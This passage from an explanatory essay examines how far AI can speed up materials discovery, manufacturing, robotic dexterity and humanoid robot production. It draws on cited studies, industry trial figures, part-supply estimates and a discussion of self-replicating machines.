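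In May 2025 MIT disowned a paper that had seemed to measure the effect on finished products. The paper, posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, covered more than 1,000 researchers at an American company. Teams with an AI tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's summary. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists whom the paper had acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

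Rock-Torcivia's article still repeats the 44% figure and credits it to the research company Cypris, which makes the figure look like independent evidence. It also repeats a claim that AI could cut development times from 10–20 years to one or two in some cases. AI could plausibly increase discoveries more than products, as the disowned paper claimed, but the paper's unreliable data can't support that conclusion. Several of the laboratory results described here show a faster route to a candidate, but none shows a shorter time to a finished product.

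### When can simulation replace an experiment?

A simulation can replace an experiment if the equations are right, a computer can solve them, and someone has measured the quantities that go into them. Simulations of ordinary structures and circuits usually meet these conditions. An engineer can calculate how far a steel beam will bend because other people have already measured how stiff steel is. Cheng and colleagues could estimate the speed and power of their layouts without manufacturing a chip because chipmakers provide measurements of their transistors for use in design software. Even in these fields, simulation mostly relies on earlier experiments, and a new manufacturing process needs new measurements.

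Materials are harder, although physicists know the underlying equations. Solving them exactly for a real crystal takes too much computing power, so researchers use approximations. In one approximate calculation, a well-known compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen appeared highly unstable, even though chemists make it. The calculations also describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, while the A-Lab works with mixed powders in a hot furnace. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between predicted stability and success among the A-Lab's 57 targets.

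AI can make such calculations cheaper and easier to run. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) reports that researchers have built a system of AI agents that carries out complex materials simulations from start to finish. But running a flawed calculation more often does not correct its errors, and an AI model trained on the results will learn the same errors. Correcting them takes either a better approximation, which more computing power may allow, or measurements of real samples.

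Friction and wear are harder still. A standard formula, Archard's law, gives the volume of material that rubs off a sliding part:

*V* = *K F s* / *H*

*F* is the force pressing the surfaces together, *s* the distance they slide and *H* the hardness of the softer one. *K* is the difficult term because it can differ by a factor of 10,000 or more depending on the materials and the lubrication. Engineers have to measure it, and it can change when dust gets into a bearing or the oil breaks down. Contact between parts is also hard to simulate. When a pin meets the edge of a hole, a shift of a fraction of a millimetre can decide whether it slides in or jams, so a small error in the simulation can give the wrong result.

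Manufacturing yield, the share of products that work, depends on many such details at once. If fatal defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, a simple model gives the yield as

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of a chip and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. For a large chip of 8 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 45%. Halving the defects raises it to 67%, so the same factory turns out about half as many working chips again without a new building. The formula is easy to compute, but *D* depends on stray particles, worn parts and slightly wrong temperatures in one particular factory. Engineers have to make wafers to find out what it is.

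### Why fixing a production line is different

An inventor needs only one success, but a production line has to get the same result thousands of times while its tools wear out and its raw materials vary. The A-Lab counted a target material as made if it formed more than half of the powder, and only 30% of its recipes worked. Those are respectable results for research, but a factory that worked this way would produce mostly scrap.

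AI has some advantages in a factory because sensors continually record temperatures, pressures and vibrations, and the same operations repeat, giving software many examples to learn from. A control program can detect that a furnace is drifting and correct it before it spoils a batch. Engineers can also build a digital twin, a computer model of a particular factory updated with sensor readings. A twin works well for finding which machine holds up the others, because that depends mainly on easily measured processing times. It helps much less with a fault that nobody has included in the model, such as a contaminated chemical from a new supplier.

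Rare faults also take a lot of production to study. To tell whether a new setting halves the share of faulty units from 1% to 0.5%, a factory would have to make about 4,700 units with each setting, by the usual statistical standards. A bottling plant could do this in an hour or so, but ASML never could, because it makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year. Engineers get round the problem by measuring something more informative than pass or fail, such as the exact position of a part. AI could help them find the right measurement, which may save more time than analysing the results faster.

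Test runs take even longer in a chip factory. Suppose a new plant needs ten six-week rounds of adjustment, or 60 weeks in total, before enough of its chips work. If AI diagnosed the problems well enough to need only four rounds, the plant would be ready in 24 weeks. If AI analysed each round instantly but made no better guesses, the plant would save only the few days that engineers now spend on analysis. Someone would still have to open the machines and replace worn parts.

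## Can AI control machines well enough to do factory work?

To replace a worn bearing, a mechanic has to find the bolts, loosen them without stripping the thread and notice if the new part goes in crooked. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, as Binder points out. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. That works well if each car body stops in the same place, but if a part lies two centimetres from where the programmer assumed, the arm misses it.

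Programming a robot costs so much that it pays only for long production runs. A fixed arm can complete a cycle in as little as ten seconds, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, but smaller Chinese factories that frequently change products still load their machines by hand. Developers now want robots to work out their movements from camera images.

### How a robot-control model works

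The usual tool is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey 89 works on the subject. In slightly simplified notation, they describe the basic model as

π(*A* | *I*, *ℓ*, *q*)

*I* stands for the current camera images, *ℓ* for the instruction and *q* for the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint positions. *A* is a short sequence of movements, and π, called the policy, gives the probability of each possible sequence. The robot carries out a likely one, takes new images and starts again. Developers usually train the model in stages:

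1. **Pretraining.** They start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. It can recognise a mug and understand "put the mug on the shelf", but has never moved anything.
2. **Demonstrations.** People perform tasks by teleoperation, for example by moving one robot arm while a second copies it. The network learns to predict the person's next movements from the images.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The network learns from further demonstrations on the particular robot and task that the customer cares about.
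4. **Practice.** Some developers then use reinforcement learning on the robot itself. In a method called RECAP, a second network estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. The policy learns from these scores, using demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts.

Developers tried RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the robot's output per hour and roughly halved its failures, according to Kadam and Parsa.

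Predicting several movements at once helps to control errors. A robot that copies people will sometimes drift slightly into a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement may then be worse. With fewer separate decisions, such errors have fewer chances to build up. Predicting sequences also helps with speed, because a large model may run only a few times a second while motors need commands much more often. A 2024 model called π0 computes a sequence in 73 milliseconds and can send up to 50 commands a second. Newer software plans the next sequence while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause.

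Most of these models use only current images and keep no record of what came before. That could cause trouble in a factory, where a tightened bolt may look the same as a loose one.

### Why robots lack data

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a rubbish bag. Training for π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data, roughly what five full-time employees work in a year. Training for LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model, used about 20,000 hours.

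Trial and error is also harder for robots than for language models, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* explains. A language model can fail at a maths problem with almost no loss, but a robot's failed attempt takes time and can break things. Google once had a room of robot arms practising around the clock, and later closed it.

Recordings of successful work also don't show a robot how to recover from mistakes. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes steering a robot into failures by teleoperation and recording the recoveries for it to learn from. The paper warns that these staged failures might differ from the ones the robot would get into by itself.

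**More robot data** is the most direct remedy. LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its developers increased the training data from 3,000 hours to 20,000. But variety seems to matter more than quantity, and robots still do worse in unfamiliar situations. After 54 demonstrations, the robot in *PACT* (2026) put a can on a tray in 17 of 18 trials at positions it had practised and 9 of 12 at new ones, though that is too few trials to measure the gap well. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) shows a larger gap on simulated kitchen tasks, where the model succeeded on 80.8% of simple tasks it had trained on but only 30.6% of unfamiliar tasks that combined several skills.

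This shortage could shrink quickly once robots are useful enough to sell. Ten thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would produce 20 million hours of recordings each year, 2,000 times as many as π0 was trained on. But much of that data would show the same part going into the same machine, so a model would learn little else from it.

**Video of people** is far cheaper to collect. The robot company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These results are the company's own, but it counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

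Nvidia's open GR00T models also improved after the company added human video. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports that on five handling tasks, such as loading a drawer and stacking blocks, version N1.5 succeeded 57% of the time and version N1.7 succeeded 88% of the time. Between those versions, Nvidia added 20,000 hours of human video, but it also added several thousand hours of teleoperation and changed the underlying network, so it is unclear how much the video contributed.

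**Simulation** lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once without breaking anything. Contact and friction are hard to simulate, but a simulator that learns from video can sometimes help. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot's average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a model that predicts what the cameras will see.

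Simulated tests can also overstate how good a robot is. Two models, π0 and OpenVLA, scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly. A newer model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. The high scores had come partly from memorising where the objects were.

### What robots have done in factories

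Trials on working production lines give better evidence than laboratory scores, although most of the figures come from the companies involved. City News Service describes Kuavo humanoids in a Chinese bearing plant. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* that four AgiBot humanoids worked a shift in a tablet factory in Nanchang. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers garment and car-parts factories. Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* covers another trial, and Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* covers one in Germany.

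| Work | Success rate | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bearing parts | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds; a skilled worker takes about 15 | City News Service |
| Final checks on tablets | Over 99.9% | 18–20 seconds per operation, similar to people | 24 Chasa |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Not given | As little as 12.9 seconds; a worker took about 18 | Xinhua |
| Separating pieces of fabric | 97% | Not given | Xinhua |
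| Fitting wheel nuts | 90.2% over three hours | Within the line's 76-second cycle | Futurism |
| Moving containers | Above 90% | 60 moves an hour | Verdict |

Small differences in these percentages have large effects. At 98% success and one part every 37 seconds or so, a Kuavo robot would fail about 15 times in an eight-hour shift. The four AgiBot robots together handled 310 tablets an hour, so 99.9% success would mean two or three failures in a shift. If 20 robots work one after another on the same product, about two thirds of the products get through without a problem when each robot succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 98% of products when each robot succeeds 99.9% of the time. A failed grasp doesn't necessarily ruin a product, because the robot can try again or a person can step in, but a factory that needs a person nearby is not fully automated.

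A robot could make up for being slow by working longer. In 24 hours, a Kuavo robot could load about 2,300 parts, while a worker who takes 15 seconds per part loads about 1,900 in eight hours. But after a year, the dozen or so Kuavo robots had run for only about 1,000 hours and made 60,000 parts. That is one part a minute, which suggests the 1,000 hours are a total for all the robots. If so, each worked about 80 hours in the year, or ten eight-hour shifts.

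Short trials also provide little evidence of how often rare failures occur. Xinhua reports that a robot at an electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to the robot's maker. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 760 tasks.

All of these robots did one job at one station, with parts they had practised on. When the Kuavo robots arrived, they couldn't grip the parts reliably and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Their success rate of over 95% in the laboratory did not guarantee success on a floor with oil stains, changing light and people walking past. Lou Lingtong, general manager of the company that makes the fabric-handling robots, told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes but cannot run a whole production flow without people. Xiaomi's president called his company's robots "interns".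 City News Service expects it to take at least eight more years before humanoids do harder car-factory jobs such as wiring, welding and painting.

### Could a better mind manage with today's machines?

Binder would reply to such results that today's AI is not yet AGI. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the skills to pilot a machine, and that the machines are already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which consist of two rigid fingers operated by a cable. One reader of the Inference essay argued that people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly count as superintelligent.

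If a person can do a task through a robot, then the robot is physically capable of it, and an AI that fails with the same robot must lack skill or information. In recent experiments, people completed tasks through robots but took longer than they did directly. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in all 40 trials both directly and through robot arms, but took seven seconds directly and 31 through the robot. Participants in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) took 37 seconds to complete a task with a fine surgical instrument by hand and 111 by teleoperation, although the gap was shrinking with practice. For the ultrasound scans in *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), remote control added less than 20% to the time.

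Part of the lost time comes from the connection between the person and the robot. The operator sees a flat or delayed picture, feels little or nothing, and has to translate hand movements into robot movements. An AI connected directly to the motors would avoid the translation, but it still couldn't feel anything if the robot had no touch sensors.

The prosthesis example is weaker than it looks, because many users of a split hook have a natural hand on the other side and can feel the pull of the cable through the harness. Grippers also work less well on smaller parts. In *YUBI* (2026), ten people used two kinds of hand-held, two-fingered gripper to move steel nuts onto a tray. They succeeded at least 94% of the time with nuts for 8- and 10-millimetre bolts. With nuts for 3-millimetre bolts, the same people succeeded about three times as often with the better gripper as with the other, so their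 intelligence didn't make up for the difference in design.

Binder's claim about remote jobs also overlooks reaction time. An animator or a mechanical engineer can stop to think between steps, but catching a slipping part requires an immediate response. An AI could therefore do every remote job and still be too slow to control a robotic hand, unless it trained a faster model or used an existing one for that task.

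A general AI model has now done some of this without being trained for the task. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows Google's model using a simple arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The model looked at an image, wrote a command, checked the result and wrote the next one. It also practised in a simulation before making a four-legged robot step on the pedal of a real bin. Google's engineers supplied ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "move until contact", which conventional software turned into motor signals. They suggested repeating the cycle of looking and commanding eight to 20 times for delicate placements. The demonstrations support Binder on planning and spatial reasoning, but Rao gives no success rates, and the quick reactions still came from software that people had written.

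### Touch, muscles and newer hands

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a video of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took four times as long. Brooks argues that AI learned speech and images so well because engineers had spent a century learning to record and transmit them. Nobody has done this for touch, and a video of someone's hands doesn't record it. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but his objection applies directly to the basic model that Kadam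 and Parsa describe, which takes no touch data as input.

The match video also shows that a full sense of touch was not strictly necessary, since the woman eventually lit the match using her eyes and what she could still feel in the rest of her hand. If robots are cheap, a factory may be able to afford a job that takes four times as long.

The Inference essay compares the 17,000 receptors with robot hands that have 17 and 94 sensors. Newer hands have more. According to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*, the Sharpa Wave has over 1,000 sensors in each fingertip and can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. That sensor count matches the number of receptors in a human fingertip. But human skin has several types of receptor that respond to different things, such as vibration and stretching, and the rest of the hand has thousands more receptors.

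More sensors have not yet given robots human dexterity. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* summarises tests in which Google DeepMind's model of that name used a Sharpa hand. It succeeded 40% of the time at handling a ziplock bag and 36% of the time at screwing something in, which requires holding the object straight while turning it. A two-fingered gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion. The tasks differ, so these results are not proof that grippers are better, but DeepMind wrote that controlling several fingers "remains challenging". Its engineers had trained the model specifically for each task in the demonstration video, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

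The shape of a hand matters as well. *PACT* gave three robot hands the same ten objects and one planned grasp for each object. A design that controlled only the positions of the fingertips succeeded in 32% of trials, and its median time was the 60-second limit, compared with 8.1 and 12.8 seconds for the other two hands. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) found in simulation that a four-fingered hand could line up two parts but could not push one deep into the other without a fifth finger. The real Sharpa hand did this assembly with one camera tracking the parts, so robots can sometimes use vision where people use touch.

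Electric motors are a separate problem. The Inference essay describes them as weak for their weight, slow to react and hard to shrink to the size of a finger. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with one hand, while the Shadow hand, one of the most advanced robot hands, can hold four. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is paying for several alternatives to these motors. For fingers, one group is developing layers of liquid droplets that squeeze together when a current flows. Others are working on air-powered muscles, stretchy materials that contract under high voltage, and magnets that could replace gearboxes. ARIA also funds three kinds of artificial skin.

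AI could suggest materials and layouts for all of these, but someone still has to test whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use. Better design tools seem to save time elsewhere in robotics. According to Verdict, the company behind the robot in the Siemens trial used simulation to cut hardware development from the usual 18–24 months to seven. But that robot mostly combined existing kinds of parts, and a new kind of muscle would need more physical testing.

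### Designing factories that need less dexterity

Factories may not need human-like hands. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. Engineers can bolt a screwdriver to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to pick one up. Brooks, despite his doubts about humanoids, gives an example of work changing to suit robots. Soft packages for home deliveries and suction-cup grippers have developed together, and suction now picks up these packages faster and more easily than any other method.

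Redesign has been expensive because engineers had to plan each tool, fixture and movement. If AI did that work cheaply, ordinary programmed arms might become worthwhile for short production runs as well as long ones, and might take over many jobs before humanoids learn to do them. Redesign suits new factories and products better than existing ones. It suits repairs least, because designers cannot foresee every way a bolt will rust or a cable will snag, even if they make every bolt easy for a robot to reach. An industry without workers has to handle those repairs too.

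A fair test would give the same robot to a skilled teleoperator and to an AI, and have both do the same unfamiliar repairs. If the person succeeded and the AI failed, Binder would be right that the hardware is good enough, and developers would need better control. If both failed, the result would be less clear, because the remote connection might have hampered the person. Repeating the test with the robot's touch sensors switched off would show how much they help, as numbing the woman's fingertips did for human touch. For factories, the most useful measure would be the hours a line runs between human interventions, tracked over months and counting robot repairs as interventions. If that number rose from hours to weeks in plants the robots had not trained in, Brooks's prediction that useful dexterity is more than ten years away would look wrong. If it rose only where engineers had removed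 the difficult steps, Brooks could still be right about dexterity, and Binder about much of production.

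## How many robots are being built, and do robots build them?

An AI that could run any machine would still have to start with the machines that exist. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its annual count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Companies installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, but the total grew by only about 410,000, or 9%, because nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. At 9% a year, the total would double in eight years. IFR expects installations to grow by about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029, more slowly than in 2025.

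China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. Its metal and machinery companies installed 78,700 of them, 44% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Some of those companies make machines, so robots may already be doing more of the work of building machines, but the category also covers ordinary metal goods. Chinese official statistics put the country's output of industrial robots at 635,056 in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than the whole world installed in 2025 by IFR's count, so the Chinese figure must include machines that IFR leaves out.

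Other kinds of robot are far more common. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. They put humanoid output at only about 16,000, but it was doubling every six months, compared with every eight years for robot arms.

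### Counting humanoids

Estimates of humanoid robot output for the same period differ by up to a factor of two. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* give the lowest figures for 2025. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* cover the first half of 2026. The Standard's article uses a count by the firm Counterpoint Research. Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* gives the highest figures, which come from China's industry ministry.

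| Source | What it counts | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERICS | Output, China | 12,800 | – | – |
| Eurasia Magazine | Shipments, world | About 13,000 | – | – |
| Denain and Rivière | Output, world | About 16,000 | – | – |
| TechNode | Shipments, world | – | About 19,100 | 60,000 |
| The Standard | Shipments, world | – | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Adamas Intelligence | Output, China | About 20,000 | Over 40,000 | Over 100,000 |

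The number of humanoid robots being built depends on what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Only 921 of them were full-size, according to both Gasgoo and UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). UBTECH defines full-size robots as those over 160 centimetres tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The small models include a desktop robot for teaching.

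UBTECH's full-size humanoids, including related services, brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan ($92,000) per robot. That is 16% less per robot than in 2025. Its small humanoids brought in 33 million yuan, or about 2,150 yuan ($310) each. They made up 94% of the humanoids UBTECH sold but about 5% of its humanoid revenue. Counterpoint must have excluded most of the small models, because it ranked UBTECH fourth in the world, behind a company that shipped about 7,000 robots. The ministry may have included them, or it may have counted robots that had not yet left the factory.

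The two largest makers are also Chinese. AgiBot shipped over 5,100 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). It shipped between 8,400 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026, depending on the count. Unitree shipped over 5,500 in 2025 and 5,900 to 7,000 in the next six months. The American companies Tesla, Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in China Economic Review's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025*.

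A factory's capacity is a poor guide to how many robots it makes. At the end of 2025, UBTECH could make more than 6,000 of its Walker S humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"*. Over the next six months, its sales of all full-size models were less than a third of the number of Walker S robots it could have made in that time.

Many humanoid robots do no ordinary work. Unitree sells mainly to researchers, schools and consumers. UBTECH says its second-largest order of 2025, worth 159 million yuan, was for a data-collection centre. Such centres record robots' movements to train AI models. Most real-world projects at the end of 2025 were still small trials that relied on subsidies, strategic investors and partnerships with suppliers, according to the trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation.

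This may be changing. By TechNode's figures, industrial and commercial uses rose from about half of shipments to more than 70% in a year. But "commercial" can include greeting visitors at an exhibition, one of the jobs UBTECH offers its commercial model for. A better measure would be how many humanoids customers keep using, and replace when they wear out, without a subsidy.

### What the humanoids do in UBTECH's factory

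On 12 September 2026 UBTECH started production at a factory in Liuzhou, southern China, built with the German company Siemens. UBTECH says the plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes, and describes it as "robots building robots". Gasgoo and Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* report how the plant divides the work, and Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* adds details of the assembly.

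| Job | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Unloading and stacking pallets, loading, moving materials | UBTECH's Cruzr humanoids, working with people |
| Carrying parts and robots around the plant | Driverless carts, forklifts and other vehicles |
| Final assembly | People, robot arms, lifting aids and rotating worktables |
| Tightening screws | People, with help from robot arms |
| Storing finished robots | An automated warehouse |

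In this factory, the humanoids move things, while people and older kinds of machines assemble the robots. The Cruzr models have wheels instead of legs, so even the humanoids are fairly close to conventional machines. Limited reliability may be one reason they don't do more. UBTECH reports that its robots succeeded 75% of the time in laboratory tests of loading and unloading parts.

Each new robot has more than 2,000 screws. If each screw took ten seconds to tighten, tightening them all would take over five and a half hours per robot. To finish a robot every ten minutes, the plant would need about 33 people or robot arms tightening screws at once, unless suppliers had already tightened some of them.

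At full speed the plant would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot takes much longer than that to make. Testing alone takes more than four hours, so at least 24 robots would always be under test. At that speed the plant would reach 10,000 robots in about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Running day and night, the same line could in principle make about 50,000 a year, given enough parts and buyers. Shenzhen Government Online reports that a line at another Chinese company, Leju, finishes a robot only every 30 minutes but also has an annual capacity of about 10,000. Leju must therefore plan to run its line for about three times as many hours.

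UBTECH boasted of going "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in under nine months, in a post quoted in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, so it appears to be comparing a year's sales with a new plant's capacity. It also aims to produce 10,000 in 2026. If its production in the first half of the year roughly matched its sales, it would have to make ten times as many robots in the second half to reach that target.

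Many of those robots might never work in a factory. In June, UBTECH (2026) announced 13,361 orders for the U1, a lifelike companion robot priced from 119,800 yuan (about $17,000). Some orders may not become deliveries, but they suggest that UBTECH could meet its target largely with companion robots.

MERICS reports that the American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 humanoids for its chip plants, and that UBTECH uses Texas Instruments' components in its robots. If the humanoids do useful work in those plants, they may be helping to make parts for other humanoids.

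### Which parts could run short?

UBTECH's factory assembles parts that many other companies make. Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice president, told Global Times that mass-producing the complex parts without China's suppliers would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage. According to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*, many humanoid parts resemble those in electric cars, which gives China a head start.

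Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could support by dividing the number made each year by the number in one robot. For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids. The part that supports the fewest humanoids limits how many can be built.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that current output could support |
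|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gears often used in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure twisting force in a joint | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull | 1,500,000 |
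| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4,545,000 |

Reducers are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers were not holding back production. But the calculation assumes humanoid makers get every reducer in the world, although industrial robots need them too. Tesla's target for Optimus works out to about a million robots a year. If Optimus needed as many of these reducers as the robot in the calculation, Tesla alone would need twice the world's current supply.

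Better hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Denain and Rivière based their figures on a fairly simple humanoid with about 22 reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the added reducers were strain wave gears, current output would support only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Existing factories also might not be able to make reducers small enough for fingers. Humanoids that only move boxes could avoid this problem with simple grippers.

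Reducers should be much easier to scale up than chips, because their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Designers can also switch between types of gear, so a shortage of one type may raise costs without stopping production. Small humanoids often use planetary gears, while designs for adult-height ones vary more, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025).

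Rare-earth magnets make electric motors small and strong. About 74% of the main metals for them come from China, according to Robots in Life's *The Future of Humanoid Robots*, an anonymous compilation that credits the figure to Morgan Stanley. Export restrictions would therefore hurt American robot makers more than Chinese ones. MERICS (2026) found that Chinese makers, in turn, depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia. UBTECH has put Chinese chips in its newest industrial humanoid but still uses Nvidia's TensorRT software to run robot-control models.

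### How many could factories make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. In their scenario, this happens at the end of 2027, and demand is so great that money is no longer a constraint. Human engineers and workers carry out the expansion. The study leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up growth after the first few waves of production.

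Denain and Rivière base one of their estimates on past emergencies. When the United States mobilised for the Second World War, annual growth in its fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones would make their output double every 10 to 16 months. Humanoid output already grows faster than that. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, as growth slows to a doubling every nine months. Three years of emergency growth would then raise it to between 10 and 30 million a year.

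Denain and Rivière's estimate from factories and parts is lower. A new plant takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, so construction would take up most of 2028. If reducer output grew in line with current plans, the world could make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If it grew 10- to 30-fold, the world could make 5 to 15 million. This higher range is the current limit of 500,000 multiplied by 10 and by 30, so it still assumes that humanoids get all the reducers. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think that more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

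The number of workers this would take is much less certain. Based on battery and car factories, Denain and Rivière estimate that assembling 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. At that density, the 110 million square feet needed to build 10 million humanoids a year would take almost 800,000 people, though Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per square foot. Even 800,000 is less than one month's output of robots, so if humanoids could do these jobs, they could soon staff the assembly plants. The factories that make the parts would also need workers.

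So far output has kept up with the trend. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times higher than a year earlier by TechNode's figures, or doubling about every six months. Counterpoint's forecast implies that growth is about to slow. If shipments reach 50,000 for the year, the second half will be about 27% higher than the first, whereas a six-month doubling time would make it 100% higher.

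These figures can't show what would happen after a jump in demand, because robots are not yet good enough to cause one. Output would have to double about every seven to eight and a half months to get from 60,000 humanoids in 2026 to a rate of 5 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 for 2030, which the world's current output of reducers could just about support.

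## Could machines make all of their own parts?

UBTECH's humanoids help build other humanoids, but neither they nor their factory could make a gearbox, a motor or a chip. No single machine can make all of its own parts. People who doubt that machines can reproduce sometimes argue that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could build an assembly line. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), which records this objection, came out of a ten-week NASA study in 1980 that designed a factory to copy itself on the Moon.

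The objection is true of cars, but a car is too small a unit to consider. An economy with car plants, toolmakers, steelworks and mines does build new assembly lines. *Applications*, another chapter of the NASA study, compares an industrial country to a growing organism of people and machines that reproduces itself. The world economy must already make all of its own parts, because it has no outside supplier. But it does so with human help, and a group of machines might need a large share of that economy to do the same without people.

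### Von Neumann's machine had its parts supplied

Von Neumann's design of a constructor, copier and controller showed how a machine could in principle reproduce itself, but it assumed a supply of ready-made parts. His rigorous proof is even more abstract. It uses a checkerboard where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Building a machine there means changing the states of blank squares. The squares never wear out and need no fuel, so the proof can't show how much ore or electricity a real machine would need, or whether it could copy itself before it broke down.

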